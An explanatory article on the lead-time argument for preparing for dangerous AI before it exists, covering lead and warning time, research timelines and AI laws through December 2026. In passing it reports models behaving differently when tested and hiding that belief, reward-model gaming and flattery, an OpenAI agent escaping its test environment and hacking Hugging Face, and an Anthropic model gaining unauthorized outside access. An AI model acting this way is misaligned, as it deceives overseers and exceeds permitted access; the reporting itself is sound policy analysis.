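# Lead-time arguments for preparing before dangerous AI capabilities exist

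## The argument and its premises

The lead-time argument is that governments and companies should prepare for dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) before it exists, because research programs, regulators and laws take years to build. If the evidence that moves them to act comes only shortly before the harm, they will start too late, however hard they work. So they have to start while many informed people still doubt the need.

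"Dangerous" here refers to particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, or finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers both, along with loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in cyberattacks, but the lead-time argument matters most for abilities that have not arrived or whose arrival is disputed. Preparing for them can mean alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend), tests for dangerous abilities, regulators with technical staff, new laws, or plans for coping with damage that the other measures fail to prevent.

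Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Preparation takes years.
2. Persuasive evidence will come fewer years than that before the harm.
3. The harm would be large and hard to reverse.
4. Some preparation is useful before the capability exists.

Preparation should therefore start before the evidence convinces capability skeptics, people who doubt that AI has, or will soon have, the abilities needed to cause catastrophic harm.

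If any premise is false, waiting becomes reasonable. A government could wait to see the danger if it could put working safeguards in place within a month, or if it expected plain signs ten years ahead. If the harm were small or easy to repair, people could treat the first accident as the warning, then mend the damage and write the rules. Irreversible harm removes that chance to learn. Bengio and colleagues describe a modest case of irreversibility in open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone may download. A developer who later discovers a dangerous ability in such a model cannot recall the copies. Finally, if nobody could do anything useful until the capability existed, early spending would be wasted.

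The argument also assumes, though proponents often leave this unstated, that the harm is likely enough and preparation inexpensive enough to justify the effort. The four premises alone don't establish this. They would also hold for an invasion from space, which would be catastrophic, hard to reverse, slow to prepare for and perhaps sudden, yet no government budgets for one. Climate economists have studied this tradeoff with two-period models, in which a government takes a first step, learns more and then revises its policy. A skeptic who accepts all four premises can still reject the argument by assigning the harm a very low probability.

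### Lead time and warning time

Lead time, L, is the time from deciding to prepare until the preparation works. Warning time, W, is the time between the evidence that persuades decision-makers and the harm itself. Suppose the harm comes in year H. Preparation that is to work by then must start by year H − L, and the persuasive evidence appears in year H − W. The distance between those two dates is

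(H − W) − (H − L) = L − W

so the work must start L − W years before the evidence persuades.

Suppose L is five years, W is two, and the harm would come in 2040. Preparation has to begin by 2035, but the evidence won't be persuasive until 2038, so someone has to start three years before those waiting for proof would agree. A government that waits until 2038 is unprotected from 2040 until its safeguards are ready in 2043.

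If L is still five years but W is eight, the evidence becomes persuasive in 2032 and preparation need not begin until 2035, so the government has three years to spare. It can wait for proof without being any less safe, and it will then know more about what it is preparing for. When W exceeds L, the argument gives no reason to act before the skeptics would.

In practice nobody knows L or W. Suppose L is five years and W is equally likely to be one year or nine. The average W equals L, but a government that waits still has a 50% chance of being four years late. If the harm is irreversible, the equal chance of being four years early does not make up for this. Proponents therefore need to show only a serious chance that W is shorter than L.

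Doing only part of the work early can also be enough. If the last two of the five years require access to the dangerous system itself, for instance to test safeguards on it, then doing the first three years of work early reduces the remaining lead time to two years, which the two years of warning just cover. L also depends on whether tasks can be done in parallel. If legislators cannot require a safety test until researchers have invented a reliable one, L is the sum of the two periods, but if both groups can work at the same time, L is the longer of the two. As a rough guide to the legal timescale, Bengio and colleagues write that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement.

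W depends on people as well as on technology, because it starts only when the evidence persuades decision-makers. The more proof they demand, the later W starts and the shorter it is, even if the technology develops at the same pace. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that too high a standard of evidence leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks. They add that in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, the language of evidence-based policy served to delay regulation and protect industry. Those precedents show that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that AI skeptics are doing so now. W may also be short for a technical reason, which is that tests can miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did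 a year earlier, so a dangerous ability could escape notice until after release. There is also much dispute about whether any sign would be clear enough to make people act together, as a fire alarm does in Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison.

### What a skeptic can grant

The year of the harm, H, cancels out of L − W. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2060 can therefore agree on the size of the head start, and neither has to believe that today's systems are dangerous. This is the argument's main concession to capability skeptics, and it distinguishes the argument from a forecast of imminent danger. A proponent of early preparation can agree with Bengio and colleagues, who wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control and that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent rate, or speed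 up dramatically.

With this concession, though, the argument shows only that work must begin before the skeptics are convinced, which may not be today. If the lead time is five years, someone who is certain that the danger is at least thirty years away can put the work aside for twenty-five. The length of the head start no longer depends on H, but the date on which it begins still does. To justify a budget for next year, a proponent has to add that the harm has a real chance of falling within the next L years.

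That is a weaker claim than it may sound, since a person can expect something to be decades away and still give it a fair chance of coming soon. Grace (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of unaided machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. The 50% date was thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey one year before, which suggests that such dates should be held loosely. The respondents disagreed over whether faster or slower progress would be better, but they broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved more priority. Research is about the mildest form of preparation, so the finding doesn't support early regulation, but it is consistent with the idea that people can want work to begin without sharing a short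 forecast.

The lead-time argument is also narrower than a general precautionary principle, which in its stronger versions would have regulators hold a technology back until its makers show that it is safe. The lead-time argument applies only where L may exceed W, a factual question whose answer can differ from one danger to another. It concludes that someone should prepare, which may or may not involve restricting anybody. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), a paper on how public bodies should manage AI, argues similarly that they cannot wait for definitive proof of every risk, and that speculative claims alone cannot justify broad restrictions. It recommends adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, watch the results and revise their controls.

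### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers who act early risk adopting rules that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues call this underlying trade-off the evidence dilemma, and they attribute it to capabilities changing quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Their own annual report has had the same problem. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained that they were issuing an interim update to the first edition because one report a year could not keep up.

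*International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first edition, said that measures taken early might turn out "ineffective or unnecessary", but that if policymakers waited, a sudden leap in capabilities might make mitigation impossible. The 2026 edition says that acting early could do harm as well as waste effort, for example by entrenching measures that do not work, and it drops the phrase about impossible mitigation. The 2025 wording is closer to the lead-time argument, while the 2026 wording is more evenly balanced, and a skeptic of regulation could accept it with few reservations.

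Neither version implies a particular policy, and Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations. The lead-time argument adds a comparison between waiting and acting early. If the danger is real and L exceeds W, waiting for conclusive evidence will leave a gap. Governments have more control over the downside of acting early, because it depends on which measure they choose. An unnecessary testing laboratory wastes some money, while an unnecessary licensing regime may hold back a whole industry.

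Governments can ease the dilemma by starting with measures that produce evidence. Casper and colleagues argue that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and deliberate about the risks, and they list fifteen regulatory goals to that end. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which quotes the first edition's statement of the dilemma, makes the related argument that carefully tailored policy can speed up the science on which later policy will depend. In the terms used above, such measures lengthen W, but they may well not lengthen it enough. If better testing moves the persuasive evidence from two years before the harm to three, a government with a five-year lead time is still two years short and has to start other measures before that evidence arrives.

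### Where AI stands in December 2026

Several abilities that experts recently called remote now exist. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians checked the 17-million-line proof with several verification programs. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. OpenAI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem in September. Ashish K. (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, observes that two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were thus solved with AI within about two months. AI also does a growing part of AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026),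 OpenAI announces that it has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The abilities remain uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

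It is now hard to maintain that AI cannot do difficult intellectual work, and capability skeptics mostly doubt that success in mathematics and code will carry over to open-ended work in the world. Even a result as striking as the Riemann proof may settle little of this dispute. Yudkowsky called it the canary that people had named in advance for dangerously advanced AI. Williams takes that reading seriously but thinks it could be completely wrong, since the same models may still struggle to plan a wedding.

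Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out a careful version of the doubt. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones, and in their own first trials expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They also expect the speed of AI's transformation of society to depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on progress in capabilities. If organizations adopt AI slowly, harms that depend on wide adoption will trail the capability, and W grows. But building a regulator or reforming a hospital system is organizational change too, so if such change is slow, L also grows. Although Kapoor and colleagues are skeptical that superintelligence will overcome all obstacles,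 they want work on society's resilience to become central now.

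## How long safety research takes, and whether it can start early

Research may be the hardest part of the lead time to estimate. A government in a hurry can pay for more researchers, but some steps have to wait for others. A team cannot test a safeguard before somebody has invented it, and it cannot repair the faults before the tests have turned them up. Suppose a safeguard needs S years of steps that must follow one another, plus P researcher-years of work that people can share out. With n researchers it takes roughly

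T = S + P/n

years. If S is four and P is sixty, ten researchers need ten years and sixty need five, while six hundred still need slightly more than four. Large teams may do worse than the formula suggests. Fred Brooks observed of software projects, in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), that adding people to a late project tends to make it later, because newcomers need training and everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

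Training researchers also takes time. Suppose each member of a field of 100 people can train one new colleague every three years. The field then doubles every three years and reaches 800 people after nine. If the problem will need 800 people, the field has to start recruiting nine years before it needs them, even if most of the research happens at the end.

Moving people from neighboring fields is quicker. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, measured in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September 2026. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who switched to safety work, and the aftermath of a July security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Workweeks are only a proxy for effort, but a company with many machine-learning engineers can evidently move many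 of them to safety work within months, and a skeptic can fairly count that against long estimates of L. However, OpenAI moved some of this staff after an incident, when some of the warning time had already passed.

### When work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked how the value of such work depends on when people do it. His reason for working late is nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to tackle it. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that AI was not the most pressing risk, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected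 value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. One is course setting, because correcting a movement's direction early prevents more wasted effort than correcting it late. Another is self-improvement, such as education or a better-run organization, which brings benefits for longer the sooner it happens. Growth can matter even more. Ord suggested that an hour spent early on bringing people into a cause could well yield a hundred hours of work later, and that work on growth or on finding a better direction might be worth ten times as much as ordinary work. He warned that growing too fast could also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

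His last reason for starting early, serial depth, is the S in the formula above. It is the closest of his reasons to the lead-time argument, and the one he was least sure of. Builders can't build the tenth story of a skyscraper before the ninth, and deep research may also require a long series of steps that must be done in order. But the examples he knew from business suggested that such a series takes a couple of years at most, and he could not say how the benefit of starting early compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

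Ord therefore recommended first building resources with many uses, such as money, skills, influence and advocates, and doing most of the specific research later. He allowed some early research where it would show whether a risk was credible or win the subject academic respect. At the time, a survey of 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, and Ord proposed emphasizing resource-building "over the next decade". That decade ended in 2024, so his schedule now favors specific research. The schedule also relies on a median date, and anyone who thought the danger had a fair chance of arriving well before 2040 had a reason to do some of the specific research early, as insurance.

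### Turbojets and Mars

Some prominent AI researchers have made a stronger claim than Ord's, that early safety work is close to useless. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made it in an interview titled *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub listed on 27 February 2015 and Splinter preserves. He said he did not work on "preventing AI from turning evil" for the same reason that he did not "work on combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". People might colonize Mars in hundreds of years and then face a real crisis, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". The better-known version came a year later at a conference in San Francisco, and *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes it as "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

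In June 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, compared asking how to make human-level AI safe to asking someone in 1930 "how are you going to make a turbo-jet safe" (BBC, quoted by TechSpot). Nobody had invented turbojets in 1930, he said, just as nobody had yet invented human-level AI, and engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable. His answer to people who were still worried, quoted in Fortune (2023), was that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it."

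Ng's timescale of centuries now looks badly wrong, but the objection doesn't depend on it. The objection is that safety is a property of a particular design. Without the design, an engineer cannot list the ways it may fail, run tests or learn from accidents, and she may spend years guarding against the faults of a machine that nobody will build. In Time's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun made this case at more length, saying that people can easily imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, while designing a reliable one takes real expertise. In his view, safe AI was a hard engineering problem that researchers had not begun to solve because they had no good design for a superintelligent system. This is the most severe form of nearsightedness, and it contradicts the fourth premise of the lead-time argument, that some preparation is useful before the capability exists.

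The history of aviation supports LeCun only in part. When Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, nobody could have said how to make one reliable. But engineers had studied metal fatigue since the railway accidents of the nineteenth century, and the United States had begun certifying aircraft and investigating crashes in the 1920s. When two Comet jet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators drew on that knowledge and experience to trace the cause to fatigue in the cabin. These were general-purpose resources of the kind Ord wanted people to build early. Aviation also became safer through accidents that society could survive. Time's editors added a note to LeCun's remarks pointing out that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind modern air safety.

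### What carried over from early research

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to use human judgments to train AI on goals that are hard to write as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behavior and picked the better clip in each pair. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the system then learned to behave in ways the reward model scored highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

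The method transferred to language models, a quite different kind of system. OpenAI researchers tried it on GPT-2 in 2019 and on summarizing text in 2020. In 2022 they used it to train InstructGPT, and people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, followed that November. Ng had himself worked on a forerunner of the method, publishing algorithms with Stuart Russell in 2000 for inferring an agent's goals from its behavior.

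This is a real but limited counterexample to the claim that nobody can do useful work before the system exists. Researchers in 2017 already had deep-learning systems to experiment on, so the case supports starting about five years ahead within one family of technology, but it provides little evidence about starting thirty years ahead of an unknown one. The method also showed a weakness in the first experiments, when a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it looked to the human judges as if it were grasping the object. Language models trained on human approval likewise tend to flatter their users, and the method gives less protection wherever people cannot judge the work.

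Mathematical agent theory did worse. From about 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied idealized agents that pursue explicit goals and reason by proof. One problem was how an agent that builds a successor could be sure that whatever the successor proves to be safe really is safe. If the successor reasons in the same formal system, the agent has to prove that everything provable in that system is true. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, a consistent system of the relevant kind cannot prove this about itself, so in the simplest setup the agent can approve only successors that reason in weaker systems. MIRI researchers found partial workarounds. In 2016 they also published logical induction, a method of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, but it is far too slow to run in practice.

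Today's language models are trained on huge amounts of text, without an explicitly written goal, and they don't choose their actions by proving theorems about them. Developers have found little direct use for the proofs. In 2024, MIRI began to prioritize policy and public communication after concluding that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Some of its concepts have lasted better than its mathematics. MIRI published a paper in 2015 on "corrigibility", the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down, and the term is now common at AI companies. The theory might become relevant again if future systems resemble the idealized agents more closely.

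These two cases suggest that early work is more likely to stay useful if it assumes little about future machines and can be tested quickly, although two cases chosen in hindsight cannot give a success rate. The preference method needed only behavior that people could compare, whatever kind of machine produced it, and its inventors could soon find out when it failed. The agent theorists had to assume a good deal about how future machines would reason, and they had no such machines on which to test those assumptions.

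### How predictable the research is

An early hope for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, bears directly on LeCun's objection. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2021 that reverse-engineering language models might even let researchers anticipate the safety problems of models "that have not yet been built" (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

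On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new ways of describing a model's thinking in less detail (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but this had proved difficult. It also changed its priorities because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor from outside, and because Anthropic needed explanations for real misbehavior, including cyberattacks by its models on real systems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

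Meanwhile, a newer approach developed quickly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have captured some of the information in the activity. They used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They published the method in May 2026. By December, according to Lindsey, tools that translate internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors in everyday use at Anthropic, though they were not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

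Both halves of that tool start out as copies of the model under study, so nobody could have made it before capable language models existed, as LeCun could fairly point out. But the people who made it came from a field that others had spent years building, and in that respect this fits Ord's advice better than LeCun's.

Experts still disagree about whether the older aim of fully understanding neural networks was too ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. He reports that, after ordinary design improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model are easy to interpret. He and his colleagues had once found almost none that were. If he is right, two leading teams moved away from full understanding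 just as it was becoming achievable.

Narrower goals are easier to schedule. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, one at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by 1 January 2027, and warned that progress on a research problem may be hard to predict. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October. That goal had a technical path and a clear test of success, which the goal of understanding networks completely lacked to the same degree. A planner who needs a figure for L should treat estimates for goals of that second kind with much more suspicion.

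### Leaving the research to AI

If AI will eventually be able to do safety research, a government or company might wait until then and finish years of work in months. OpenAI adopted a version of this plan in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a vast scale. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, ten months into the four years. Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. The episode does not refute the technical idea, but it is a reason to doubt that a company would carry out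 such a plan on time.

The idea of automating alignment research has since become far more plausible. OpenAI argued in September 2026 that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, double the rate in March, and their rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% over the same months. OpenAI cautioned that some of the increase may come from researchers having learned which tasks to hand over.

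Agents greatly increase n in the formula, since a company can run thousands at once. They also shorten S, except where a step has to wait for a training run or for someone's judgment. These waits matter more as everything else speeds up. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output. In the first part of 2026, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The company also wrote that it could not assume safety would keep pace with capabilities. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

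Alignment research is especially hard to automate because its results are hard to check. A proof checker can confirm a theorem no matter who wrote the proof, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a new system will behave well in situations nobody has tried. If an AI doing this research is itself misaligned, its mistakes may not be random. People therefore need to do enough alignment research to trust their first automated researchers before they can hand over the rest.

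MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the intelligence explosion*, ask which other problems can wait. They consider a period when AI does the work of human researchers and compresses a century of technological progress into a decade or less. A problem can wait if it will arise only after trustworthy superintelligent help is available and if nothing important will have been settled by then. Problems that arise earlier cannot wait, and neither can opportunities that close early. An opportunity may close early because the first decisions set precedents, because a measure takes a long time to work, or because rivals will share power more readily before they know who will win.

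MacAskill and Moorhouse's most speculative example is space. The first country or company to exploit resources beyond Earth could turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance, so they want international agreements in place well before anyone has that lead. A capability skeptic may find this as remote as Ng's example of overpopulation on Mars. They also propose spreading understanding of these problems now, so that decision-makers need less time to get up to speed later. This takes fewer resources and directly shortens L.

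The possibility that AI will later make today's safety research redundant may justify a large cut in that research, but not postponing all of it. If each doubling of effort on a problem brings the same additional benefit, the best budget for the problem is proportional to the probability that today's work will still matter. If there is a 90% chance that AI will make the work redundant in time, the problem should get a tenth of what an equally important one would get if AI could not help with it.

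AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up dangerous capabilities too, and so shorten the warning. Let R be the years of research in the lead time, I the years that institutions need afterward, and k the factor by which AI accelerates both research and the approach of the harm. The necessary head start becomes

L − W = R/k + I − W/k

Suppose research takes three years, building institutions takes two, and the warning time is six years. The lead time is then five years, so a government can wait for proof and still have a year to spare. If AI makes everything except institution-building four times as fast, the lead time falls to two years and nine months, but the warning time falls to a year and a half, and a government that waits for proof is fifteen months late. This result assumes that warning time shrinks as fast as research time. If the harm depends on slow adoption by organizations,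 as Kapoor and colleagues' view would suggest for some dangers, much of the six years remains and AI's help with research is a clear gain.

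## How long laws, regulators and safety institutes take to build

If AI cuts safety research to months, building institutions becomes the slow part of preparing. Two years is a convenient figure to use in an example, and governments have now passed enough AI laws to check that figure against real dates. A law protects nobody until someone enforces it, so counting only to the date of adoption underestimates the lead time.

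| Law or bill | First proposal | Adoption | Entry into force | First enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | April 2021 (chapter on these models added later) | May 2024 | August 2024; duties from August 2025 | Information requests, 24 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024; duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | Not before December 2027 |
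| EU Digital Omnibus on AI (postponement) | November 2025 | June 2026 | 27 July 2026 | Not applicable |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Legislature, August 2024; veto, September 2024 | Never | Never |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Penalties possible from 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | Legislature, June 2025; signature, December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | Penalties possible from 1 January 2027 |
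| US FRONTIER Act | Draft, June 2026; bill, July 2026 | Pending | – | – |
| US MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | December 2026 | Pending | – | – |

### Brussels, the states and Congress

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, according to their capabilities. It entered into force three years and three months after the European Commission proposed it. Bans on eight practices, including social scoring, took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Developers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks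 after its powers began. That was five years and four months after the Commission proposed the Act.

The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or decides who gets a loan, are taking longer still. They were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, a provisional deal came in May 2026, votes followed in June, and the law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first deadline. The process took eight months, although the law's main purpose was to gain time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls its changes more cosmetic than real. The last high-risk rules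 will now apply in August 2028, more than seven years after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

American states have moved faster. In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut the models down. The legislature passed it that August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, agreeing with critics that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of their use. Wiener's less demanding second bill, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It took effect just under a year after it was introduced. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's similar RAISE Act six months after the legislature passed it, once legislators had agreed to amendments that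 moved it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

Congress has introduced many bills but passed no comparable law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that would have suspended some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Seven weeks later they introduced the part on advanced models as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* rightly calls this fast for Congress. Progress then slowed, and by mid-September none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

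*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of 4 December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. It is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer.

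Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in July 2027, they would begin in January 2029. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately after passage. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

### Where the time goes

Drafting is rarely the slow stage, and people can do it years ahead. When the European Commission drafted the AI Act, it could copy the EU's general scheme for regulating product safety. But that scheme assumes that a product has a specific purpose. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes how general-purpose models risked falling outside the scheme while the Act was still under negotiation, so legislators had to add new provisions. Such revisions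 are a cost of writing law before the technology is clear. Still, legislators agreed on the new chapter in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT appeared, and they probably could not have done so without an existing bill to amend.

The Parliament and the EU's member governments took longer to bargain, reaching that political agreement two years and eight months after the Commission's proposal. Politicians have little reason to make concessions over a bill that is not advancing, so they cannot finish bargaining in advance without passing a law. They can, however, pass a law whose powers stay dormant until needed. A failed bill may also shorten the next negotiation. SB 53 benefited from a year of argument over SB 1047 and from the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom commissioned from experts after vetoing SB 1047.

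Technical standards have caused the worst delay in Europe. The AI Act states its requirements in general terms, and companies that follow official "harmonised" standards are legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. Legislators cited the missing standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

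An early start therefore helped less than it should have. International bodies had been writing AI standards since 2018, and European committees could adopt their work directly. Lewis and colleagues explain that the work is long and highly technical, and most participants come from large multinationals because few others can spare the experts. Standards for dangerous capabilities also can't be written until reliable tests exist, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It relies instead on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in under ten months. The code guides companies but does not give them the legal presumption that standards would.

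Hiring is the easiest stage to begin early, since a government can recruit engineers before it knows exactly what they will enforce. Yet the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office gained its powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU AI Act's advisory forum of outside experts did not elect its chairs or adopt its rules of procedure until 16 November 2026, more than three months after enforcement began (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

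The United States may face the same shortage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a proposed federal testing requirement would bind developers only to the extent that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, had the capacity to apply it. The proposal relied on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. The institute suggested that government testing might be quicker and more independent, since it would need to cover only about five leading developers.

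Legal challenges come last, because a court needs a dispute before it can settle what a law means. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient and sent the companies formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). But the Act exempts research, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption covers testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). If they are right, the Act does not cover the first serious incidents since its adoption. Careful drafting can reduce this kind of uncertainty, though drafters would have had to foresee in 2023 that a model under test might attack another company.

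Formal investigations could open in December and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. That would be about five months after the Hugging Face attack, which is quick by the standards of European law and was possible because the Act and the office already existed. Enforcement is still slow, since the Commission was still reading the companies' answers months after the incidents.

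### Britain's institute and two emergency laws

The strongest evidence against long institutional lead times comes from Britain, where a government taskforce on advanced AI went from announcement to published test results in thirteen months. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June, when the responsible department had one full-time researcher on frontier AI. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had published its software for testing models, along with its first results. It had tested five leading language models and found that simple tricks could bypass the safeguards on all of them.

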